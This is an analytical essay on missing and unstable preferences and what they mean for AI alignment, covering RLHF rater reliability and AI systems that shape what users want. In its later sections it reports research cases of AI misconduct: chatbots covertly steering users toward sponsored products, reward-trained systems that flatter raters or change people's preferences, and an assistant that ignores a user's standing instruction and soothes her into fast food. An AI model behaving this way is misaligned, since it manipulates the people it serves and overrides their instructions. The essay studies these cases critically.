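Economists face a similar problem when they want to know which policy would make people better off but those people's choices conflict. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Many behavioural economists would treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Hausman, who supports this approach, calls it preference purification.

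Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach imagines a perfectly rational agent inside each person and a faulty psychology that distorts the agent's consistent preferences. They know of no psychological theory that explains how such an agent would arrive at its preferences. They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. But there is no comparable standard for deciding whether $7.12 is too much for a mug or $3.12 is too little.

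Their main example is Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The argument runs as follows:

1. SuperReasoner knows everything relevant about cake and fruit and makes no errors in reasoning.
2. His reasoning may still not determine which is better for him, all things considered.
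3. Like Joe, he feels inclined to take whichever is more prominent.
4. If his reasoning favours neither, acting on this inclination violates no principle of sound reasoning.
5. So Joe's choices can depend on the display without being mistakes, and there may be no hidden preference for an economist to recover.

An economist could insist that a rational person must have complete preferences. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a preference, arbitrarily if necessary, but that wouldn't mean Joe already had it.

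Regan would reject step 2, the crucial one, because he thinks there is always an answer. Hausman can't easily reject it. According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman argues that sound reasoning makes preferences consistent but denies that it always makes them complete. In a rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

A defender of purification could drop the inner agent and define someone's purified preferences as the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent. This works when there is only one way to make them consistent. But the agent who gives pay a weight of 0.45 when choosing between the jobs and 0.55 when pricing them could become consistent by using either weight throughout. Consistency therefore doesn't determine which job she prefers.

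Other replies come from a symposium on Sugden's 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden describes Cass Sunstein as replying, roughly, that some errors are so obvious and so harmful that economists don't need a definition of error. This is reasonable when someone buys overpriced electricity, but it doesn't help when someone is choosing between two good jobs.

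*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms more fully. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had earlier proposed a method that sets aside a choice only if the person misunderstood the options and a choice they made with a proper understanding contradicts it. If the remaining choices conflict, the method leaves the options unranked. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma chooses between a yellow box of pears and a red box of apples. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. She would have taken the red box if she had looked inside, so the method counts the red box as better for her.

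Sugden accepts this example but objects to another, in which people value an investment differently depending on whether they see its rate of return or its final payout. Bernheim and his co-authors treat the valuation based on the payout as correct for people who don't understand compound interest. Sugden replies that the rate and the payout are two ways of describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. This objection seems weaker than the one about cake and fruit. People who don't understand compounding can't tell from the rate how much money they will have, and the money is what they will spend.

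The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can be defended against Sugden's criticism if economists rethink its normative foundations. As Sugden describes her view, people's latent preferences are the ones they would reach by reasoning well from their current interests, without changing the most basic of those interests. Sugden answers that people's sense of what matters to them may depend on context as much as their choices do.

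Bernheim and Rangel's method is the most useful of these for missing preferences, because it lets an analyst leave some options unranked. If the agent with two offers understands both jobs and takes A on some occasions and B on others, the method ranks neither above the other. It can't show whether she lacks a preference or is careless.

Sometimes, though, an analyst needs a complete ranking. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor treating an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about treatment were inconsistent. They suggest that the doctor could "regularise" the answers, adjusting them to fit a consistent model without claiming that the patient secretly had those preferences. Economists do something similar when they assign one home address to a person who has two. An AI developer could likewise assign the agent a weight of 0.5 on pay because the system requires a number. This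 is easier to defend than claiming to have discovered her true weight, but the developer is then responsible for the weight chosen.

### What the inferred reward stands for

On Regan's view, people's choices can be evidence about which job is better. If the people with standing preferences judged independently, and each was slightly more likely to be right than wrong, 75 votes out of 100 would be strong evidence that A is better. The pickers' choices would not be evidence, since they depend on the order of the letters. In either case, the fitted reward is at best an estimate of the jobs' value, and everyone's choices could reflect the same mistake.

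Raz would say that the value of the jobs permits either choice, as would Hájek and Rabinowicz. If so, a fitted reward that ranks A higher shows that people tended to choose A when either choice was permitted, and a system would be wrong to infer that A is the better job. Choices may still be good evidence of which jobs are eligible. If almost nobody takes a job with a pay score of 6 over job B, that job may well be ineligible.

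On subjectivist accounts, the reward inferred from one person's choices can represent what she wants, provided she acts on it. If she has settled a gap in the way Wang describes, the reward represents what she wants now, and an observer shouldn't infer that she wanted the same thing before she deliberated. A reward fitted to a whole group may represent nobody's desires. Among the people with standing preferences, 75 want A more and 25 want B more, and the 1.10 reflects how many people prefer each option, not how strongly they prefer it.

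Chang's account raises a different problem, because a reward fitted to an agent's choices mixes her given reasons with the ones she has created. With a weight of 0.5 on pay, the two jobs score equally until she commits to the financial security of job A, which adds a bonus of 0.8 to A's score. A model that scores jobs only on pay and interest can reproduce this lead only by giving pay a weight of about 0.63, which is outside the range she accepts. If her commitment concerned only job A, the model will overestimate how much she cares about pay in every other choice.

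For deflationists like Elson, the pickers' reward represents their habits and the order of their mail, so a system that acted on it would be treating a habit as a value. A deflationist who defines preference as a pattern in choice could call the same reward a preference if it predicted the pickers' choices. But it predicts that nearly all of them will choose A with the raise over B, when only three quarters do.

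## What stated preferences measure when they are used to train AI

Chatbot developers usually ask people what they prefer instead of inferring it from their behaviour. They show someone two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the chatbot on the answers. People can state a preference without having one, even though asking them looks more direct than watching them choose jobs.

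### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages:

1. Raters compare pairs of responses, or score single responses.
2. The developer fits a reward model to their answers, often with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the responses raters favoured get higher scores.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

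The second stage treats each answer as a report of a preference. Suppose someone with the two job offers asks a chatbot for advice. One response recommends job A for its pay, and the other recommends job B for its interesting work. A rater who marks the first response as better may care more about pay, think it is better argued, or have no view and want to get on to the next pair.

The instructions also affect what people's answers measure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which response they would prefer to receive. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a reference answer and told them to put correctness first. Annotators who follow the second instruction make a judgement that can be right or wrong regardless of what they want, so gaps in their preferences matter less.

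### Answers with and without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer and illustrate them with 44 cases from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. In each case, one person scored identical responses at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

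| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example, with one rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view; the rater answers to complete the task | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view the rater puts together from whatever stands out | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A failure of the procedure, such as a misread task | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
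| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on public opinion. In 1964, Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers on some issues were close to random.

A preference gap doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Someone who has thought hard about two jobs and ranks neither above the other has plenty of views about both, so her lack of a preference isn't a non-attitude. If she had to answer, she would probably construct a preference. But some raters who work out an answer on the spot may be discovering what their attitudes already implied, and Ghafouri and colleagues would count some of them as constructing a preference too.

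The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They treated inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. A rater might instead have been unsure how to use the scale, giving a greeting 50 one time because there was nothing to like and 100 another time because nothing was wrong. The researchers also chose the 44 cases because their scores were inconsistent, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are.

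Their estimates of how often raters are inconsistent also vary. In the main analysis, scores differ by at least 15 points in 20% of closely similar PRISM pairs, while an appendix using the same similarity threshold gives 55%. More than half of the inconsistent pairs in the main analysis contained responses that were not identical, so some raters may have had good reason to score them differently.

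The researchers tested how wording affects ratings using PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. Three pairs of prompts made what they considered the same request in different words. In 17% of 281 comparisons, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

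When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency may bias the results as well as add noise. But they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, adjusted for how that person used the scale, so a rater who carefully distinguished mild cases from severe ones could count as inconsistent. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

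They propose four checks:

- **Time:** show raters the same item again later. Different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- **Wording:** ask the same thing in other words. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
- **Order:** swap the two responses. Different answers suggest that the rater is making little effort.
- **Related items:** compare answers to items about the same value. Conflicting answers suggest that the rater has no coherent position, or a real one that is still unsettled.

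For comparisons between two responses, a rater's score on the first three checks is the share of repeated items she answers the same way. Guessing would produce a score of about 50%. A developer could give low-scoring raters less weight in training, or rewrite the items that raters answer inconsistently.

A rater who always picks the longer response could pass the first three checks without preferring the responses she picks. The checks also can't detect raters who understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can still answer consistently.

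### Whether a 75% choice rate is a weak preference

A defender of current practice can argue that inconsistent answers are still informative. If a rater picks one response 75% of the time, she has a weak preference for it, and a developer can reasonably train on that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument when her answers vary because she weighs legitimate considerations differently each time. They reject it for non-attitudes, where there is no preference to measure, and for variation caused by wording or order, which a reward model should not learn.

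The reply is partly right, as the example of the two jobs shows. If job A scored about 8.7 for pay, an agent who chose a weight at random from her range each time someone asked would pick A about 75% of the time. A developer who discarded her answers would therefore lose information about her values. But she would still have a preference gap, because about a quarter of the weights in her range favour B, and picking B would not be a mistake.

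Suppose a rater doesn't read the responses and picks the one on the left 75% of the time. If A is always on the left, she picks A 75% of the time, just as the agent does. If the developer puts A on the left only half the time, her rate falls to 50%, while the agent's stays at 75%. Randomising the order removes the effect of this habit from the results, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a habit of picking the longer response.

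Wording effects are harder to deal with. Ghafouri and colleagues classify the reactor ratings as constructed preferences, which they think carry some information, but they also say a reward model shouldn't learn from variation in surface wording. A developer has to judge whether the difference in wording gave the rater a good reason to change her answer, which no consistency check can determine.

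Some developers might prefer to keep all the answers and model error in more detail, for instance by giving each rater her own error rate. This could help predict what raters will say, but it would not show whether an unpredictable rater has a weak preference or none. That difference matters if the reward model is supposed to represent what people value.

### Asking the same people again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair used personal information about them. Ten people returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons. They favoured the same response both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few people this difference could be due to chance. The remaining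 cases may include answers of "about the same" as well as reversals.

Researchers studying how AI systems might learn moral preferences have run larger studies that ask people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons about 6–20% of the time. They were more consistent when seven of the eight listed features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly divided. Preference gaps would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary mistakes about difficult comparisons.

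A population can be evenly split because people firmly disagree or because each person is undecided. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) separated these possibilities by showing 82 people each repeated pair twice a session for up to ten sessions.

| Contested pair | Split between the two patients | Average share of a person's answers that matched their usual choice |
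|---|---|---|
| First | 63% to 37% | 86% |
| Second | 53% to 47% | 86% |
| Third | 72% to 28% | 88% |

Someone who answered twenty times by tossing a fair coin would give her more common answer about 59% of the time on average. Most participants were well above this, so the near-even split on the second pair came mainly from disagreement between people. Consistency varied considerably among participants, though, and some may have been close to guessing.

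People can also agree with each other more than with their earlier selves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. These scores were not preferences, but they show why agreement between raters is a poor substitute for a retest. A developer who drops items that raters disagree about could discard stable disagreements, like the one over the second kidney pair, and keep answers that the same raters would not repeat.

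Some judgements are much more consistent when repeated. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently because raters don't have to weigh one good feature against another.

### Letting raters decline to choose

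Raters can report that they have no preference only if the form lets them, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that few datasets of human preferences include that option. People often use it when they have it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgements were "about the same". On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11% across pairs of chatbots, rising to 21% for closely matched pairs.

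Allowing ties also changes how much people seem to disagree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time and favoured opposite options 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, only one annotator reported a tie. If both had been forced to choose, some of these cases would have looked like disagreement.

Developers can't assume that forced answers from undecided people cancel out. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 62 people answering questions about kidney patients could say "flip a coin", while another 60 had to choose a patient. The two groups' results differed both when the researchers discarded the undecided votes and when they split them evenly. Some undecided people may have had a slight preference that they revealed only when they had to choose. Others may have resembled the pickers who took whichever offer letter was on top.

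A tie option doesn't distinguish a preference gap from indifference. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* defines a tie as two equally good responses, and uses a separate label when both responses are bad or annotators can't judge them. Neither label suits a rater who understands two good responses but neither prefers one nor considers them equal. Wang considers adding an "incommensurable" option, but doubts that raters could reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty without careful conceptual work. A developer could rely on a few experts instead, but they would not represent the public.

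This is a good objection to the label, but raters don't need to know the concept. A developer could run the small-improvement test on two tied responses, for instance by correcting a small error in one and asking the raters again. That would help rule out indifference, though not uncertainty. The extra comparisons would cost money.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem, because an AI judge can give a definite verdict and reverse it on the next run. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models expressed indecision much less often than people did when both could choose a coin flip. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that AI judges' verdicts on identical pairs of responses flipped 13.6% of the time on average.

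Raters can also assess each response separately. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, and why. More than one response can be acceptable. If asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, a person could reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts a majority accepted at least two responses.

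That percentage is less informative than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and people who accepted responses at random at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. Their written explanations are better evidence that different answers can be reasonable. The method measures something closer to Raz's idea of an eligible option than to a preference, since a rater can accept two responses and still prefer one.

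### Aiming at norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people build their preferences from values and norms. They propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to their social roles instead of with preferences. The norms for an AI careers adviser, for example, might require it to be honest about pay and to ask what the client cares about. It could follow both norms even if the client had no preference between two job offers.

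*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) builds on this critique in a review of 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. The review found that most of the papers don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. Because the critique informed the analysis, the review is not fully independent support for it, but it does suggest that many researchers use preferences to represent values without justifying this.

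Wang objects that norms for a role can leave gaps too. A careers adviser should respect the client's wishes and also warn her about likely mistakes, and there may be no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Wang also expects preference data to remain important, because they are plentiful and the alternatives tend to be less democratic, since they give experts more influence.

The objection is right that norms won't settle every choice, but they can still be a useful target. They can rule out dishonest advice and leave the system free to give any of several honest answers. They can also require it to ask the client before recommending a job. The choices they leave open matter most when the system has to act and the remaining options would affect her very differently.

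### Asking for reasons

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why people change their answers, and call for data about their reasoning. Someone may change her mind about a kidney patient because she has thought more carefully or because she is tired. They think an AI system should take account of the first kind of change and ignore the second.

Their study offers some evidence on whether people's priorities are steadier than their verdicts. For each session, they fitted a model of how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, then compared the models' predictions across sessions. They split people at the median on the stability of their answers and on the stability of their models. Of the 404 participants, 55 had relatively unstable answers but relatively stable models, as we would expect if they cared about the same things throughout and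 wavered over close cases. But 153 were relatively unstable on both measures. The two measures are linked, because erratic answers make the fitted model erratic.

The researchers also asked people who completed all five sessions to rank the features and describe how they had decided. They asked only once, so the answers can't show whether stated reasons are more stable than choices. People's explanations also call for caution, because participants in the experiments with swapped photographs sincerely explained choices they had not made. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants gave their reasons while making difficult comparisons. This leaves less time to forget the real reasons, but having to explain a choice might also change it.

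Even stable reasons may not settle a comparison. The agent with two offers could say every time that pay and interesting work both matter to her, and that she would never take A over B if A's pay score were only 6. A developer could use these reasons to learn roughly which weights she accepts. The reasons might be much steadier than her verdicts, but they still wouldn't determine which job she prefers. If the developer pressed her for an exact weight, she might construct one for the occasion, as she might have done with a verdict.

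## Learning preferences while influencing them

A chatbot that advises someone for months can prompt her to construct an answer. It then acts on that answer, and its advice affects what she thinks about before she answers again.

### How an adviser can create the preference it records

The process is a loop:

1. The system asks a question or makes a recommendation.
2. The person responds, and her response depends partly on what the system asked or showed her.
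3. The system fits a model of her preferences to the response.
4. It uses the model to choose its next question or recommendation.

Suppose a careers chatbot always brings up pay first. The agent with two job offers has no preference between them, but with salaries on her mind, she answers as if her weight on pay were 0.6, the top of her range. The chatbot records that she prefers A. If it had brought up interesting work first, she might have used a weight of 0.4, and it would have recorded that she prefers B.

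So far the chatbot has only misread her preferences. Now it starts sending her advertisements for well-paid jobs and asking how each salary compares with A's. After a few weeks, weights below 0.52 no longer seem reasonable to her. A is ahead at every weight she still accepts, so she now does prefer it. If the developer asks her again in different words, she will confirm the chatbot's record, even though it was false when the chatbot made it.

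One-sided questions can also mislead a system about someone who has complete preferences. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) gives the example of two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. Pair B is more comfortable, and pair A is better on a third feature. If the system asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, a shopper who cares most about comfort will say "comfort". So will a shopper who cares most about the third feature but values comfort over battery life. The system recommends B to both, although the second shopper would be better off with A.

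Li tested such questions on simulated shoppers in 40 cases. One language model wrote the question, and a separate recommender, which was not told which product was sponsored, chose a product. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When Li told the question-writer to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70%. Telling the question-writer only that the platform would benefit from a sale changed nothing. The test shows how a system can misread people's preferences, but because the shoppers' preferences were fixed, it could not show how a system might change them.

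People often need help to form a preference, so a system can't avoid the problem by influencing them as little as possible. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a new hiker who has never heard of lug depth, which affects where she can safely walk in a pair of boots. Asking her how deep she wants the lugs is useless until someone explains them. In a study, 25 people imagined they were shopping for a sweater and could ask for examples or an explanation when they were unsure about a feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after examples and 75% after an explanation, though some may have answered only because the researchers asked a second time.

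Saracay and colleagues call this constructing preferences, but their formal model gives each user a target item from the start. In that model the user discovers which features of the target she wants, so a good system can help her find the right answer, whereas the careers chatbot has no such target.

### Scoring outcomes when preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of systems that can change the people they serve. Instead of one fixed reward function, their model has one for each cognitive state the person could be in. A cognitive state, θ, covers everything in her that affects her evaluations, and the system's actions can change it as well as the world. The total score over H steps is

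Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

where s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is the system's action and s_{t+1} is the next state. The designer has to decide which θ should do the scoring.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal when the system stops. In his normal state he gives each showing a score of −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he gives it +100. Suppose Bob starts out normal, the system runs for three days, and doing nothing scores 0. Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives then work out as follows:

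| Objective | What scores the system's actions | Showing the theories on all three days | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's preferences on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows them |
| Final | The preferences he ends up with | 300 | Shows them |
| Initial | The preferences he starts with | −300 | Nothing |
| Natural shifts | The preferences he would have had without the system | −300 | Nothing |
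| Constrained real-time | His preferences on each day, if they develop as they would have without the system | Not allowed | Nothing |
| Myopic | His preferences today, ignoring later days | −100 on the first day | Nothing |
| Privileged | The preferences the designer considers correct | −300 or 300 | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function he could come to have | Not allowed | Nothing |

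Under the real-time objective, later gains can outweigh Bob's negative first reaction. The system only breaks even over two days, but it comes out ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

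The final objective gives the system even more freedom because it places no weight on Bob's early objections. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can therefore score well by flattering or persuading the rater.

Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob only because he starts out normal. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way, and would lead him back to conspiracy theories if he recovered by chance. Such a system can also push people to change. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores outcomes by his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there.

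The natural-shifts objective would do the same to the poet if his ambition would have lasted without the system. It also wouldn't help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. The constrained version rules out all influence on preferences, so a tutor using it could not lead a student to enjoy mathematics. A myopic system doesn't plan to change anyone, but it will choose clickbait that people enjoy today and resent later. A privileged reward function could represent what someone would want under ideal conditions, but the designer has to choose those conditions.

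Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows only policies that score at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. From these it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without scoring worse under another. This guarantees that no version of the person would have been better off, by their own standard, without the system. But it also rules out any policy that even one version would rate below doing nothing, so often the only policy left is to do nothing.

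Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could also fit a case in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and then loves. Most people would want a system to treat this differently from the conspiracy theories, but no objective that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases. This is a more serious problem than the flaws of any one objective, because every objective of this kind shares it.

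The model also leaves out preference gaps, because it assigns every cognitive state a complete reward function. Before the careers chatbot influenced her, the agent with two offers had no single weight on pay, so her initial preferences don't determine which job should score higher. A designer could treat each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as a separate reward function, but job B would score higher under some of these functions and lower under others. A designer using the initial objective therefore can't fault the chatbot for overriding a preference for B, because the agent never had one.

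### Limits on how far a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so developers should govern how they do it. They base this on three claims: people have several layers of preferences, from momentary urges to lasting values; these preferences change over time; and interactions, including questions about those preferences, help construct them.

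In their model, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she should not look back on what happened with too much regret.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
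- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, where these affect her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The careers chatbot could satisfy most of these. Everything it told the agent about salaries may have been true, and she may be glad to have taken A. Bounded influence is the constraint most likely to rule it out. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline, then add up the differences:

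Σ d(E[θ_t | system], E[θ_t | baseline]) ≤ B

Here θ_t is her preferences at time t, E is the expected value, d measures distance, and B is the limit on the system's influence. Suppose a chatbot that gave pay and interest equal attention would leave the middle of her range at 0.5. The one that leads with pay moves it to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 over three sessions. The differences from 0.5 add up to 0.12, which is within the limit if B is 0.15 but not if B is 0.1.

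A chatbot could satisfy this constraint and still influence her. If it tossed a coin at the start and then pushed her towards either 0.56 or 0.44, her expected weight would still be 0.5, so the formula would give zero influence even though the coin toss had determined her final preference. Kanwal and Tran also cap the difference at each step to limit the speed of change, but this limits how far she has moved, not how quickly.

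Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective, because the person judges the outcome using preferences that the system may have shaped. The other constraints have to make up for this, and they depend on choices that Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open, including the limits, the baseline and how to measure preferences. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They propose a framework and report no test of a system that follows it.

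### Measuring changes in beliefs and in preferences

A chatbot may lead the agent to prefer A by telling her a new fact, such as that A offers free childcare. If the chatbot adds no facts and she comes to prefer A after dwelling on the salary, it has changed what she wants. Most experiments on AI persuasion don't separate these two kinds of influence.

The largest effects may depend heavily on information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Their advantage seemed to come from supplying more information quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length. An experiment in *How AI Responses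 Shape User Beliefs* (2025) similarly found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone shifted beliefs the most.

Changes in attitude are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A signature doesn't establish a preference either, since someone may sign without having decided what she thinks.

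Shopping is closer to the case of the two jobs. In two preregistered experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose an e-book to receive. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better on average than the rest.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
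|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% |
| Chatbot that promoted them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them, with no instruction to hide it | 61.2% |

Participants could then exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, so most people who had kept a book still wanted it.

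This suggests the chatbots did more than talk people into a choice they immediately regretted. But keeping a book shows only that someone values it at more than a dollar, and they might have liked the book they would otherwise have chosen just as much. The chatbots may also have told people things about the books that they didn't know, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from changing what people wanted.

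In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs as well as choices. In two of their experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI system or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, 70.1% of those who talked to AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person.

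Most of this difference came from the human conversations. By the study's counts, about 68% of the AI group had chosen AI at the start, so the share rose by only two or three points. In the group that talked to a stranger, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. People who talked to AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and those who talked to a stranger found people less judgmental, so some of the shift was probably a response to new evidence about what each conversation was like.

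In a 28-day trial with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could choose both. The researchers had randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics, or anything they liked. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 points in the unrestricted group, but did not rise in the impersonal group, so daily chatbot use alone is unlikely to have caused the change. Participants may have learned that AI was good at personal conversations, or they may have come to want something different from those conversations. The study also relied on what people said they would choose.

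### When the person later endorses the result

Suppose employer A pays for the careers chatbot. The agent takes job A. A year later she is glad she did, and she is still glad after learning how the chatbot worked. The accounts of how people settle preferences differ on whether the chatbot wronged her.

On Regan's view, it matters whether A was the better job. If B was better, the chatbot gave her a distorted view of the evidence, and she is still mistaken even if she is happy with A. If A was better, she reached the right answer, but only by luck, since the chatbot would have steered her to A either way. Raz would say both jobs were eligible, so the chatbot led her into an error only if it convinced her that A was better.

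Those who think people discover what they want can make a similar complaint about her attitudes. If her weight on pay was 0.45 all along, the chatbot hid this from her. Unless she would have felt the same without weeks of thinking about salaries, her later satisfaction is not evidence that she wanted A.

Wang's account suggests a different objection, that her desires changed without her deliberating about them. She can partly make up for this by asking now whether she wants to care this much about pay. If she decides she does, the preference becomes her own, though her original choice still didn't come from deliberation. It is hard to say exactly when influence bypasses deliberation, because a friend who happened to mention the salary first would also have affected her thinking.

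On Chang's account, the chatbot can't commit in her place, because only her will can create the reason. But it can lead her to drift into job A, and then wrongly record that she committed to the higher pay. If she commits to A's financial security a year later, she gains a reason to stay, but this doesn't mean she had that reason when she accepted the job.

A deflationist like Elson can say that either job was acceptable, so swaying her toward one did her no wrong in itself. He can still object to the consequences. The employer might have offered her more money if the chatbot hadn't made her so keen, and a chatbot that advises thousands of undecided people could leave other firms short of staff. Her endorsement counts against a complaint about her own welfare, but not against these objections.

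On any of these accounts, her endorsement counts for little if she would have been equally glad to have taken B after talking to a chatbot that mentioned interesting work first, and for more if she would have regretted B.

Carroll and colleagues describe an AI assistant that overrides a user's earlier preference. To protect her health, Alice tells the assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that it can satisfy her more easily by soothing her worries, and she ends up happily eating fast food. She endorses the result, but her earlier self would have been horrified, and the assistant ignored a clear instruction.

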